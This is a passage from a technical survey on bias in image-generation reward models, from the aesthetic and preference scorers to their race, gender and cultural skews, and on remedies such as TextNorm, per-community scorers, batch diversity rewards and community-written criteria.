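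A scorer can also depend on very few people. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, investigated the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which rates a picture's beauty without reading a prompt. Developers used it to select training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The predictor learned from three collections of ratings:

- about 256,000 photographs from an English-language competition website, with roughly 200 ratings each;
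- about 146,000 generated pictures, where the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings;
- about 27,000 pictures of logos and other designs, rated by 18 volunteers.

In the second and third collections, the typical picture had a single rating. Christoph Schuhmann, who built the predictor, weighted the three collections equally because he liked the results best that way.

### Scores that depend on who is in the picture

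Mannering and colleagues next tested whether scorers had learned the raters' preference for attractive faces. They used an editing model on 100 photographs of faces to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive". The table gives the correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score. MPS, like the other four scorers, learned from people's preferences.

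| Scorer | Correlation with the "attractive" edit |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For the first four scorers, no attribute correlated more strongly with the score than attractiveness. The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, but HPSv3 also gave higher scores to more attractive faces in two sets of unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in each.

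ImageReward was less affected, probably because of how its developers collected their data. They asked raters to judge agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, whereas PickScore's developers asked people to click the picture they personally preferred. ImageReward's raters also described each picture and gave it numerical ratings before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. When the researchers gave ImageReward a detailed caption for each face instead of "a photo of a face", the effect of attractiveness disappeared.

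But ImageReward has other biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside HPS, PickScore, VQAScore and CLIP on three collections of counterfactual images, sets of pictures that differ mainly in a person's race or gender. CausalFace contains synthetic faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in different occupations, and PAIRS shows them in various jobs and surroundings. The researchers paired the pictures with prompts such as "a photo of an honest person" or "a photo of a nurse" and compared the scores within each set.

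HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering words such as "dishonest", so they seem to favour White faces whatever the prompt. VQAScore ranked White people highest for flattering words but much lower for unflattering ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

Gender differences were largest for occupations and followed American employment figures, with each gender scoring higher in jobs where it is the majority. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women. These effects were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because uniforms and workplaces also influenced the scores. The image sets are not perfectly controlled, since earrings, facial hair and backgrounds sometimes changed along with the person.

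### The art and people an aesthetic score favours

Taylor and colleagues looked at which pictures the LAION predictor rates 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for "high-quality" training data. Among about 1.2 billion captioned pictures from the web, the captions of those that passed mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. Captions about Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also over-represented, while those about Jews and Muslims were under-represented. Captions are an imperfect guide to what the pictures show; for example, they rarely mention that someone is White.

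The researchers also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached a score of 6.5, and 60 of those were Japanese woodblock prints. The table shows six of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
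| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that art is judged by White, Western tastes. The figures only partly support that description, since European sculpture scored about the same as African and Oceanian art, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest. Much of the pattern seems to come from a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects, which the researchers also mention as a possible cause. The effect on culture can still be much the same, because a tradition known mainly for its carvings or ceramics will lose most of its pictures at this threshold.

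Realistic works also tended to score higher. In a collection of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 by Pablo Picasso. Taylor and colleagues did not train a generator on the filtered pictures, so their audit shows what the filter removes but not how that affects a generator's output.

### What happens when a program adjusts the noise

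Reward models can change the pictures a generator produces without changing the generator's weights. The ReNO method starts from random noise, generates a picture and calculates how to change the noise so that the next picture scores higher. Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated this 100 times per picture, using three generators that produce a picture in a single step.

One experiment tested whether ReNO would change a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt mentioned neither. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations, as in "a photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators rarely draw some groups for such prompts, so the researchers first searched for noise that produced, for instance, a Black female doctor. They then ran ReNO from that noise and used a classifier to label the person before and after.

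| Scorer used by ReNO | Share of non-White people labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

With HPS or ImageReward, the classifier relabelled as White more than 80% of the people it had first labelled Black. People it had first labelled White almost always kept that label. More than 39% of the women also became men with ImageReward, and 26% with CLIP.

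The generators may also be part of the cause. They tend to draw White people, which is why the researchers had to search for the starting noise, and almost any change to that noise might lead back to a White person. But when the researchers optimized for lower scores instead, non-White people mostly kept their labels, and with HPS and ImageReward more people from other groups became Black. That is hard to explain without a preference in the scorers. The figures are less reliable for comparing scorers, because ReNO's settings weight each scorer differently.

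All these figures also depend on the classifier. The researchers built it from CLIP and the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of people who stated their own race and gender. They divided the portraits into eight groups, each combining one of four races with one of two genders, and averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of the portraits in each group. The classifier assigned every generated person to the group with the closest average, however ambiguous the picture. The researchers stress that it measures resemblance, not identity, and they describe no check of its labels against people's judgements. A simple tendency to label people "White" can't explain the results, though, because most of the same classifier's labels didn't change when ReNO lowered the scores.

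A second experiment used prompts that stated the person's gender and sometimes their race and an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza. Another classifier rated each picture's sexual or otherwise unsafe content as neutral, low, medium or high. With PickScore, the share of pictures rated above neutral rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Including "low" ratings raises the totals, but it applies to both genders and so doesn't explain the gap.

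Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that standards for what is too revealing differ between communities, so the same change could be unremarkable to one group and offensive to another.

ReNO can also override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues used it with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With one generator, PixArt-α, average attractiveness, scored from 0 to 1 by a model trained on people's ratings of photographs, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but its score rose as the images stopped matching.

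In a smaller test of 300 faces with the same generator and scorer, 61 people changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite with ImageReward and CLIP, so these methods do not all shift images toward the same gender.

### From preference data to tuned generators

Changing a generator's weights has had similar effects. Mannering and colleagues tuned two generators, one on HPSv2.1 and the other on PickScore. Over three passes through the training data, the faces from both became more attractive, younger and more female. When the researchers compared pictures that the second generator, which produces only faces, made from the same noise before and after tuning, non-White faces had often become White.

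*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) tunes a generator on Pick-a-Pic, the preference data used to train PickScore. It warns that gender stereotypes in that data may similarly lead to overly feminised people for neutral prompts, but does not measure the effect.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias from preference data to generated output, in video rather than images. They examined which gender people preferred in the training data for two scorers, and how three scorers rated pictures of men and women doing the same 42 activities. They then tuned copies of a video generator on each scorer and had three vision-language models label the people in the resulting videos. On 400 videos, these labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

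| Scorer | Preference in its training data | Scorer's preference for men | Share of men in tuned generator's videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | Men, for 18 of 26 activities | 0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Women, for 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Not published | −0.10 | 61% |

The third column is the gap between men's and women's average scores, in standard deviations, so a negative number means women scored higher. The last column is the index that Cai and colleagues report, converted to a percentage. The share of men was 90% before tuning.

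Training amplified gender bias only with HPSv2.0, although Cai and colleagues emphasise amplification. The other two scorers made the videos more balanced because their preference for women offset the generator's tendency to show mostly men. For PickScore, it is also uncertain whether people preferred women in the first place. If they had no preference, women would come out ahead for 11 or more of 18 activities about a quarter of the time by chance.

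The size of a scorer's preference did not predict its effect well. All three scorers were developed from CLIP, which already had a gap of −0.07, and the gaps for PickScore and HPSv2.1 were close to that. Yet tuning on PickScore cut the share of men by 21 points, and tuning on HPSv2.1 cut it by 29. HPSv2.0 had a far stronger preference, but the share of men was already 90% and could rise by at most 10 points.

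Generators trained with the same scorer can change in opposite directions. T2V-Turbo, a video generator, was trained on HPSv2.1 and two other rewards. Its share of men was 92%, compared with 88% for the generator it was based on.

The published results for ethnicity need more care. They seem to show White people becoming much less dominant after tuning on either version of HPS. However, the index measures each group's distance from an even split, and the published numbers add up only if that split covers just the groups that appeared at all. Four groups appeared before tuning and two afterwards, so the baseline changed. Correcting for this gives the following counts for the 420 videos whose prompts mentioned only "a person":

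| Generator | White | Middle Eastern | East Asian | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 374 | 34 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 371 | 36 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

These counts are reconstructed, but every row gives whole numbers of videos that add up to 420. They suggest that tuning changed the White majority only slightly. But both versions of HPS removed the few Black and East Asian people. Indian and Southeast Asian people did not appear in any version.

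The two studies also had different results for HPS. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people highest, but in the scenes that Cai and colleagues tested, both versions rated White people slightly below the average for all groups. One study used mainly faces and occupations and the other used everyday activities, so a scorer's racial preference apparently depends on the kind of picture. An audit that uses portraits may therefore be a poor guide to how a scorer will rate pictures of weddings.

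### Whether a cultural scorer would do the same

Chang and Chen's scorer shares some of the conditions that produced these biases. It starts from a general vision-language model, and its visual encoder stays unchanged in training, so it can still use associations the encoder learned earlier between faces and other features. However, the comparisons with CLIP suggest that the starting model is not the main problem and that what the raters reward probably matters more. CLIP's scores showed no particular link with attractiveness and hardly any preference for men, whereas most of the scorers trained on people's preferences showed a link with attractiveness, and HPSv2.0 showed a preference for men.

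The cultural scorer also depends on few raters, with three per picture and as few as 25 for a whole country. Unlike the volunteers behind the LAION predictor, these raters come from the country shown, but their shared tastes could still become the standard for everyone else there.

Correlated features are a greater concern. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, pictures that raters judged higher in quality also tended to get higher overall scores. If an attractive face makes a picture seem better made, as Mannering and colleagues found, a picture of a Hindu wedding with a beautiful bride could outscore a more accurate one with a plain bride. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to reward beauty as if it were cultural accuracy.

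Asking raters how well a picture reflected its prompt, rather than which picture they liked, offers some protection against bias. This is closer to ImageReward's instructions than to PickScore's. However, ImageReward had a weaker preference for attractive faces but one of the strongest shifts towards White people, which suggests that careful instructions can reduce one bias without affecting another.

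The best reason to expect a different result is that cultural labels can penalise the error that general scorers encourage. For the prompt "a doctor working in a hospital", a person of any race is correct, so raters have no reason to mark an image down for showing a White doctor. But if an image of a Hindu wedding in India showed a White family, Indian raters would probably mark it as wrong, and a scorer trained on their ratings should learn to penalise it.

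Cai and colleagues show that labels aimed at a particular bias can reduce it. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures with the same activity and ethnicity but different genders, and always labelled the woman's picture as preferred. Tuning on the resulting scorer reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%, still a majority, while the opposite labels raised it to 98%. The researchers could create the labels automatically because their prompts stated each person's gender. Cultural labels, however, have to come from people, and Chang and Chen had only about 2,300 training pairs.

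Cultural labels also discourage only pictures that raters consider wrong. A White family eating breakfast is plausible in Brazil, South Africa or Canada, so raters there have no reason to mark it down. If the scorer slightly favours lighter skin, the labels won't correct this, and training could remove most darker-skinned Brazilians from the pictures. The same problem arises with age, beauty and wealth in every country. A cultural scorer is therefore likely to reduce obvious mismatches, such as an Indian wedding full of White guests, but less likely to keep the Indian guests from becoming less varied.

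When a prompt doesn't indicate a culture, the score must depend on whatever else the raters tended to reward. If developers combine a cultural score with general scores for beauty or preference, the generator will also be exposed to the biases of those scorers.

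## Methods that limit the errors

Researchers have proposed remedies for several of these errors, but have tested most of the remedies on general image scorers or on text. The KL penalty limits how much training changes a generator, but it restricts good and bad changes alike. An extra score such as ArtifactReward works only for faults that someone has already recognised. Other methods address overconfident scores, preferences merged across communities, lost variety and missing cultural knowledge.

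### Comparing a prompt with near misses

A scorer can rate a picture highly for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, introduced a correction called TextNorm, which scores the same picture against several similar prompts with different meanings. For "a photo of two dogs", these might include "a photo of three dogs". If the picture scores almost as well for three dogs as for two, the scorer is probably not responding to the number, so TextNorm lowers the score:

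corrected score = e^(s₀/τ) / (e^(s₀/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₘ/τ))

Here s₀ is the picture's score for the real prompt, s₁ to sₘ are its scores for the contrasting prompts, and τ controls how much the differences count. The table shows two invented pictures for a Hindu wedding prompt, with τ = 0.5.

| Picture | Score for "Hindu wedding" | Score for "Sikh wedding" | Score for "engagement party in India" | Corrected score |
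|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple under many garlands | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Couple beside a sacred fire | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

The garlands raise all three scores, so most of their effect disappears and the picture with the fire ranks higher. A bias toward golden light or attractive faces would also cancel out if it affected the scores for every prompt equally.

But TextNorm can strengthen other errors. If the contrasting prompts for a Polish family's breakfast only name other countries, a generator can easily widen the gap between the original prompt's score and theirs by putting a Polish flag on the wall. Contrasting prompts that describe the mistake, such as "a Polish family eating breakfast in folk costume", would work better. Kim and colleagues studied how generators commonly fail and gave descriptions of those failures to a language model, which wrote the contrasting prompts.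 For cultural errors, people from the country would have to provide the descriptions.

It is also unclear whether TextNorm would suit Chang and Chen's scorer. The scorer learned only from comparisons between two pictures for the same prompt, and nothing in that training makes its scores for one picture comparable across prompts, such as a Hindu wedding and a Sikh wedding. TextNorm worked with ImageReward and PickScore, which also learned from comparisons between pictures, but nobody has published a test with a cultural scorer.

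To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues collected 27,500 pictures for 550 prompts and had three people judge whether each picture matched its prompt. The table shows roughly how often each scorer rated a matching picture higher than a non-matching one for the same prompt.

| Scorer | Matching picture scored higher |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4% |
| With random contrasting prompts | 64.1% |
| With contrasting prompts from a language model | 78.0% |
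| With those prompts and ImageReward added | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a second scorer, and badly chosen contrasts did harm.

Kim and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the corrected score. With reward-weighted fine-tuning, people preferred the result for agreement with the prompt about twice as often as they preferred generators tuned on ImageReward or PickScore alone. With DDPO, the advantage in agreement was larger, but picture quality suffered. The researchers suspect this is because the labels used to adjust TextNorm came from people who had mainly considered agreement. A cultural score adjusted only on accuracy labels could similarly improve accuracy but reduce acceptability. The training prompts also came from the benchmark used to adjust TextNorm, which made the test favourable to it.

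*GARDO* (2025) has the same aim but adjusts the KL penalty instead of the score. The penalty is stronger where the reward is more uncertain, so that it doesn't hold back changes unnecessarily. GARDO also alters the advantages to encourage variety. In one experiment with a reward for readable text, Flow-GRPO raised the reward but reduced image quality, while GARDO kept better quality and variety. For a country missing from the labels, such as Nepal, the method would help only if the scorer were detectably uncertain there. If the scorer confidently applied Indian standards to Nepali weddings, the penalty would not get stronger.

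### Several scorers with the same blind spot

A developer can also combine several scorers and penalize pictures whose scores vary between them. In one version, Kim and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance from the average score. If two scorers give a picture 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, so with a multiplier of 1 the picture gets 0.51. A picture that gets 0.55 from both scorers has no variance, so it stays at 0.55 and ranks higher.

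Disagreement among scorers reveals only the errors they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits each judge's error into a part common to all the judges and a part specific to that judge, and shows that their disagreement gives no information about the common part. If three scorers all overrate an image of a garlanded bride by half a point, their scores agree, so the variance penalty doesn't correct the error.

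Averaging doesn't remove the errors that scorers share either. If the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three scorers reduces the variance of the error by 27%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 40%. Training can then exploit the remaining error.

Cultural scorers could easily share errors. If a base model's visual encoder gives a Marathi sari and a northern one almost the same numbers, every scorer that keeps that encoder unchanged, as Chang and Chen's does, will have trouble telling them apart, however good its training labels are. Scorers built on different base models avoid this problem, but if they all learn from *CULTURALFRAMES*, they still inherit the same raters' views. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reviews earlier experiments in which combining scorers helped most when they already differed before reward training.

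Combining different kinds of reward can also lead to cluttered images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) discusses a reward that combines a general preference score with faithfulness to the prompt. The generator included more of the requested elements, but the paper warns that this reward may encourage extra objects that make a concept easier to recognise but clutter the picture. The cultural version of this fault would be emblem stuffing, where the extra objects are recognisable symbols of a culture.

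### A scorer for each community

Better calibration doesn't help if the score represents an average view that few people hold. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues point out that language models trained on merged feedback tend to average out different groups' styles and norms, and can produce answers that many groups don't prefer.

One alternative is to train a separate scorer for each community. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for text in seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They used PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of conversations with language models. Their method, SCPO, works as follows:

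1. A general reward model scores both answers in each pair that people in the country ranked.
2. A filter removes pairs where the general model already agrees with those people.
3. Each remaining pair receives a weight, which is smaller the more strongly the general model disagrees with them.
4. The researchers train the country's scorer with the Bradley-Terry loss, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

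If s₊ is the general model's score for the answer that people preferred and s₋ its score for the other one, the weight is:

W = min(e^((s₊ − s₋)/β), 1)

With β = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.82 if the general model scores the rejected answer 0.2 points higher than the preferred one, and 0.14 if the gap is 2 points.

The table shows the results for a small scorer from the OpenAssistant project. The last column covers only pairs where the country's raters and the general model disagree.

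| Training | Average accuracy, seven countries | Accuracy, Mexico | Accuracy on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 51.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 60.9% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 52.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 56.8% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 67.7% | 40.6% |

Oh and colleagues report that SCPO improves on ordinary training with the same country's pairs by up to 7 points. In their table, Mexico gains the most, but the average gain is only 0.6 points, or 1.3 with adjusted settings. With Tülu 3, a larger reward model, ordinary training reached 62.9% and the best version of SCPO reached 63.0%. In the small model, most of the improvement over the general scorer came from using the country's own judgements, which ordinary training also does.

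Selecting pairs by disagreement helped somewhat. With the adjusted settings, accuracy averaged 63.7% with pairs selected by the filter and 60.3% with the same number kept at random. But a scorer trained only on disagreements, without weights, did worse than guessing overall, presumably because it learned to contradict the general model even where the two should agree.

The weights rest on a debatable argument by Oh and colleagues that a very strong disagreement with the general model is more likely to come from a careless rater or an extreme view than from a real cultural difference. That may be reasonable for conversations, but general image scorers are known to favour certain faces and styles, so the strongest disagreements about images may be the corrections that matter most. If a general scorer rated a demeaning picture of Kampala 2 points above a respectful one, the Ugandan raters' objection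 would count only 0.14 times as much as an ordinary pair.

If each community has its own scorer, the system needs a rule for choosing which one to apply to each prompt. In a conversation, the obvious choice is the user's community, because the user reads the answer, but a picture also affects the people it shows. If a German travel agency asks for a picture of a village in Uganda, choosing the scorer by the user's location would apply German expectations, while choosing it by the picture's subject would apply Ugandan ones. The Ugandan evaluators who objected to repeated pictures of rural poverty would have a say only under the second rule.

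Choosing a scorer by subject requires working out the community from the prompt. "A Hindu wedding" could take place in India, Nepal, Bali or London, and always selecting the Indian scorer would ignore the other possibilities. Users could name the community, but many won't know that the choice matters. A sensible default would use the culture that the prompt names and, if several fit, give different pictures to different communities' scorers. Developers would still have to decide which communities get a scorer.

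Country is also a crude way to divide people, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes grouping raters by patterns in their preferences instead. This could separate Iranians who expect a family meal to be served on a cloth from those who expect it at a table, but the prompt rarely shows which group the user has in mind. Smaller groups also leave less data to train each scorer. Chang and Chen's roughly 2,300 training pairs average about 230 per country, before any division within countries.

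### Rewarding a batch for its variety

A community's own scorer can still remove variety, because training favors what most of its members prefer. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring a batch of pictures together.

Suppose a generator makes two pictures of an Iranian family meal. One program scores how clearly each picture shows a meal on a cloth, and another scores how clearly it shows a meal at a table. The average reward adds each picture's two scores and averages the sums. The batch reward adds the best cloth score in the batch to the best table score.

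| Batch | Cloth scores | Table scores | Average reward | Batch reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two meals on a cloth | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| One meal of each kind | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

The two batches have the same average reward, but the mixed one has a clearly higher batch reward. The simplest version of the method credits each picture with the amount the batch reward would fall without it, calculated separately for each kind of meal. In the mixed batch, removing the table picture lowers the best table score from 0.9 to 0.1, so that picture's credit is 0.8. In the other batch, the two cloth pictures duplicate each other, so neither gets any credit.

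The same idea explains what the generator learns over many batches. If each picture shows exactly one kind of meal, and q is the share of pictures showing a particular kind, the chance that this kind appears at least once in a batch of k pictures is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The expected number of kinds in a batch is the sum of these chances over all kinds. With two pictures per batch, it is 1.02 if 99% of meals are on a cloth, 1.39 if 73% are, and 1.5 if half are. With one picture per batch it is always 1, so a reward that scores pictures one at a time gives no incentive for variety.

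Equal shares are not always the right target. With two kinds of picture, a custom that one family in 50 follows would appear in half the pictures. The formula also allows unequal weights, although Onoda and colleagues used equal ones in their generator experiments. For two kinds of picture and two pictures per batch, weights of 1 and 3 make the best shares 25% and 75%. A developer could use these weights to aim for the one picture in four that the workshop participant in Pakistan asked for.

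Onoda and colleagues tested the method on perceived race, not culture. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using scores from CLIP for five racial categories, then generated 16 pictures for each of 200 new prompts about occupations. Their fairness score is 1 when the five categories appear equally often and 0 when only one appears.

| Judge | Original generator | Tuned with single-picture rewards | Tuned with batch rewards |
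|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| FairFace | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The improvement also appears with the two judges not used in training, so the generator didn't merely exploit CLIP. Automatic measures of picture quality and agreement with the prompt stayed the same or rose slightly. However, all the measurements were automated, and the five categories leave out Middle Eastern and Indigenous people, among others.

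Applying the batch reward to culture would require a list of the customs to cover and a program to recognise each. It would not protect customs missing from the list. The list would also have to depend on the prompt, since balancing racial categories makes sense for "a doctor" but not for a Hindu wedding in an Indian village. The batch reward also doesn't check accuracy, so an image of a meal at a table would earn credit for the table even if the food were implausible. A developer would need to combine the reward with an accuracy score.

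### Measuring variety across countries

GeoDiv, which Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, introduced, could detect such a loss without a list of customs written by hand. Language models write questions about an object and its surroundings, such as what a house is built of or what kind of road is visible, along with possible answers. A vision-language model answers the questions for every picture in a set, and also rates from 1 to 5 how wealthy the scene looks and how well maintained the object is. For each question, the diversity score is:

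(e^H − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of the actual answers. H is zero when every picture gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. For a question with two answers, a 50–50 split scores 1, a 73–27 split scores 0.79 and a 99–1 split scores 0.06. A drop like this would make the loss of the Iranian family's table obvious.

Basu and colleagues applied GeoDiv to 160,000 generated pictures of ten everyday things, such as houses, cars and plates of food, in 16 countries. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of Egyptian houses, 99% of the houses were stone. Across the four generators tested, 77% of pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved one. The pictures consistently made India, Nigeria and Colombia look poorer and more worn than the United States, the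 United Kingdom or Japan. FLUX.1-dev's pictures were polished but had little variety, so better visual quality after tuning would not guarantee that a model's pictures were still varied.

In one test, the vision-language model matched the majority answer of three people on 86% of the questions. In a second test, its ratings of wealth and maintenance correlated at 0.76 and 0.69 with those of people from the countries shown. The second test didn't include Nigeria or Turkey because the researchers could not find participants there, so no Nigerian has confirmed the ratings behind one of the study's main findings.

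GeoDiv also doesn't measure accuracy or acceptability. Images meant to show Egyptian houses would get a high diversity score even if they showed ten styles that nobody builds in Egypt. GeoDiv is most useful for comparing a generator before and after tuning. If diversity fell sharply, developers would know which pictures to examine.

### Looking up unfamiliar objects

Unlike these methods, *CAIRe* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a scorer some of the information it lacks, drawing on sources outside the model. The program compares a picture with images of about six million things in BabelNet, a multilingual database. It finds the 20 closest matches, chooses the one whose name best fits the picture and retrieves its Wikipedia article. A language model or vision-language model then uses the article to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the picture is to each culture the user has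 named.

Retrieval helped most with rare objects. The researchers tested 68 of them, with labels such as individual cities in Indonesia or religions. Without retrieval, the best model scored 41.0 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels. A related language model reached 68.9 when given an article instead of the picture. The test favoured retrieval somewhat, because the researchers included only objects with a Wikipedia article.

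The benefit was small for common subjects such as breakfasts and weddings. On generated pictures, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.56 when the best model could use retrieved articles. The method worked better for India, Germany and Russia than for Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria, possibly because the database covers the last three less thoroughly.

The score measures relevance to a culture rather than accuracy. If a generator draws baozi for a prompt about Chinese New Year dumplings, CAIRe may correctly identify the baozi, find that they are Chinese and give the picture a 5. It doesn't compare the retrieved object with the prompt, which it would have to do to detect the mistake. A stereotype can also score high because it can be highly relevant to the culture.

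### Criteria written with the community

Community-written criteria can include details that reference works leave out. Johnson and colleagues developed their criteria with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, and people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. In hour-long online workshops, participants discussed real and generated pictures of two objects per community. The researchers turned the comments into short lists of yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them.

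The participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for writing and reading braille, can have a standard or a braille keyboard. Participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard because it better represents blind people's tactile culture. GPT-4o's criteria for the same device included a display for visual feedback, which would be useless to a blind person.

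Even good criteria need a judge that can apply them. A researcher and GPT-4o each applied the lists to 50 generated pictures per object. The last column shows the agreement a judge would get by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Researcher approved | GPT-4o approved | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
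| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement was 78% to 88%, but for five of the six objects, a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed at least as often. GPT-4o also approved too many pictures of every object except the board game. Only about a quarter of the notetaker pictures it approved met the criteria, so a generator trained on its verdicts would often learn from faulty pictures.

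The judge's accuracy varied by criterion. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid characters. Johnson and colleagues found that participants considered many of the criteria it judged badly to be especially important. Developers could test the judge on each criterion separately and have people assess those on which it is unreliable.

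Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria can reproduce the dominant view. The criteria also cover only single objects, not scenes such as a wedding or a family meal.

### What the different scorers cost

| Scorer | Work for each picture | People's work beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Chen's single-pass scorer | One run of a small model, 0.21 seconds | Ratings of thousands of pictures |
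| CAIRe | A database search, then one model run per culture with an article to read | None for a new object already in the database |
| Community criteria | A large model checks each criterion | Workshops for each object |

Scoring every picture in the hypothetical training run would take about 60 hours instead of 30 at the speed Chang and Chen measured for a simple GPT-4o rating, and checking several criteria would take longer. Johnson and colleagues ran their judge five times per picture and averaged the results; doing this in training would multiply the work by five. CAIRe also needs a searchable index of the whole database, and its model has to process much more text than a single-pass scorer. But in training it would have to rate each picture only for the culture in the prompt.

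Producing the criteria takes participants little time when there are only a few objects. If each participant attended one workshop, the six lists took 27 hours of their time, or 4.5 hours per object. At that rate, the 300 items in *CuRe* would require 1,350 hours, not counting the researchers' own time. This is far less than the 25,600 hours people would need to rate every picture in the training run, but the criteria would still cover only objects.

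The slower scorers also provide a weaker training signal. If a picture must meet every criterion and none of the racing boat pictures in a group does, they all score zero and the generator learns nothing from them. Counting how many criteria each picture meets would give a more useful score. It would be practical to train on a fast scorer and periodically check samples of pictures using retrieval and community criteria.

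### A test for a tuned generator

A convincing test would compare the tuned generator with the original and with a third version, trained in the same way on a general preference score. The third version would show how much of any gain came from pictures simply looking better. The test would have six parts:

1. **Fresh pictures.** All three generators make several unselected pictures for prompts that neither the generators nor the scorer trained on.
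2. **New raters.** People from each culture, who did not label the training data, compare the pictures without knowing which generator made them. They can also answer that they have no preference.
3. **Separate questions.** Raters judge accuracy and acceptability separately, and also look at whole sets of pictures for repetition and missing groups.
4. **Results by culture.** The developer reports each culture separately and includes some that the training labels left out, such as Nepal.
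5. **An independent scorer.** A scorer with a different base model and different training raters scores the same pictures.
6. **New labels on tuned pictures.** People choose between pairs of pictures that both come from the tuned generator, and the developer checks how often the original scorer agrees. If its accuracy has fallen from 83% to near 50%, further training on it is pointless.

Comparing the tuned generator with each of the other two would require 12,000 judgements if three raters judged each pair, with 200 pairs per comparison in each of ten countries. At two minutes per judgement and the rates that Nayak and colleagues paid, this would cost $4,000 to $6,000. Each country's result would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The set judgements and new labels would add to the cost, but the total would still be much less than the cost of having people rate every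 training picture.

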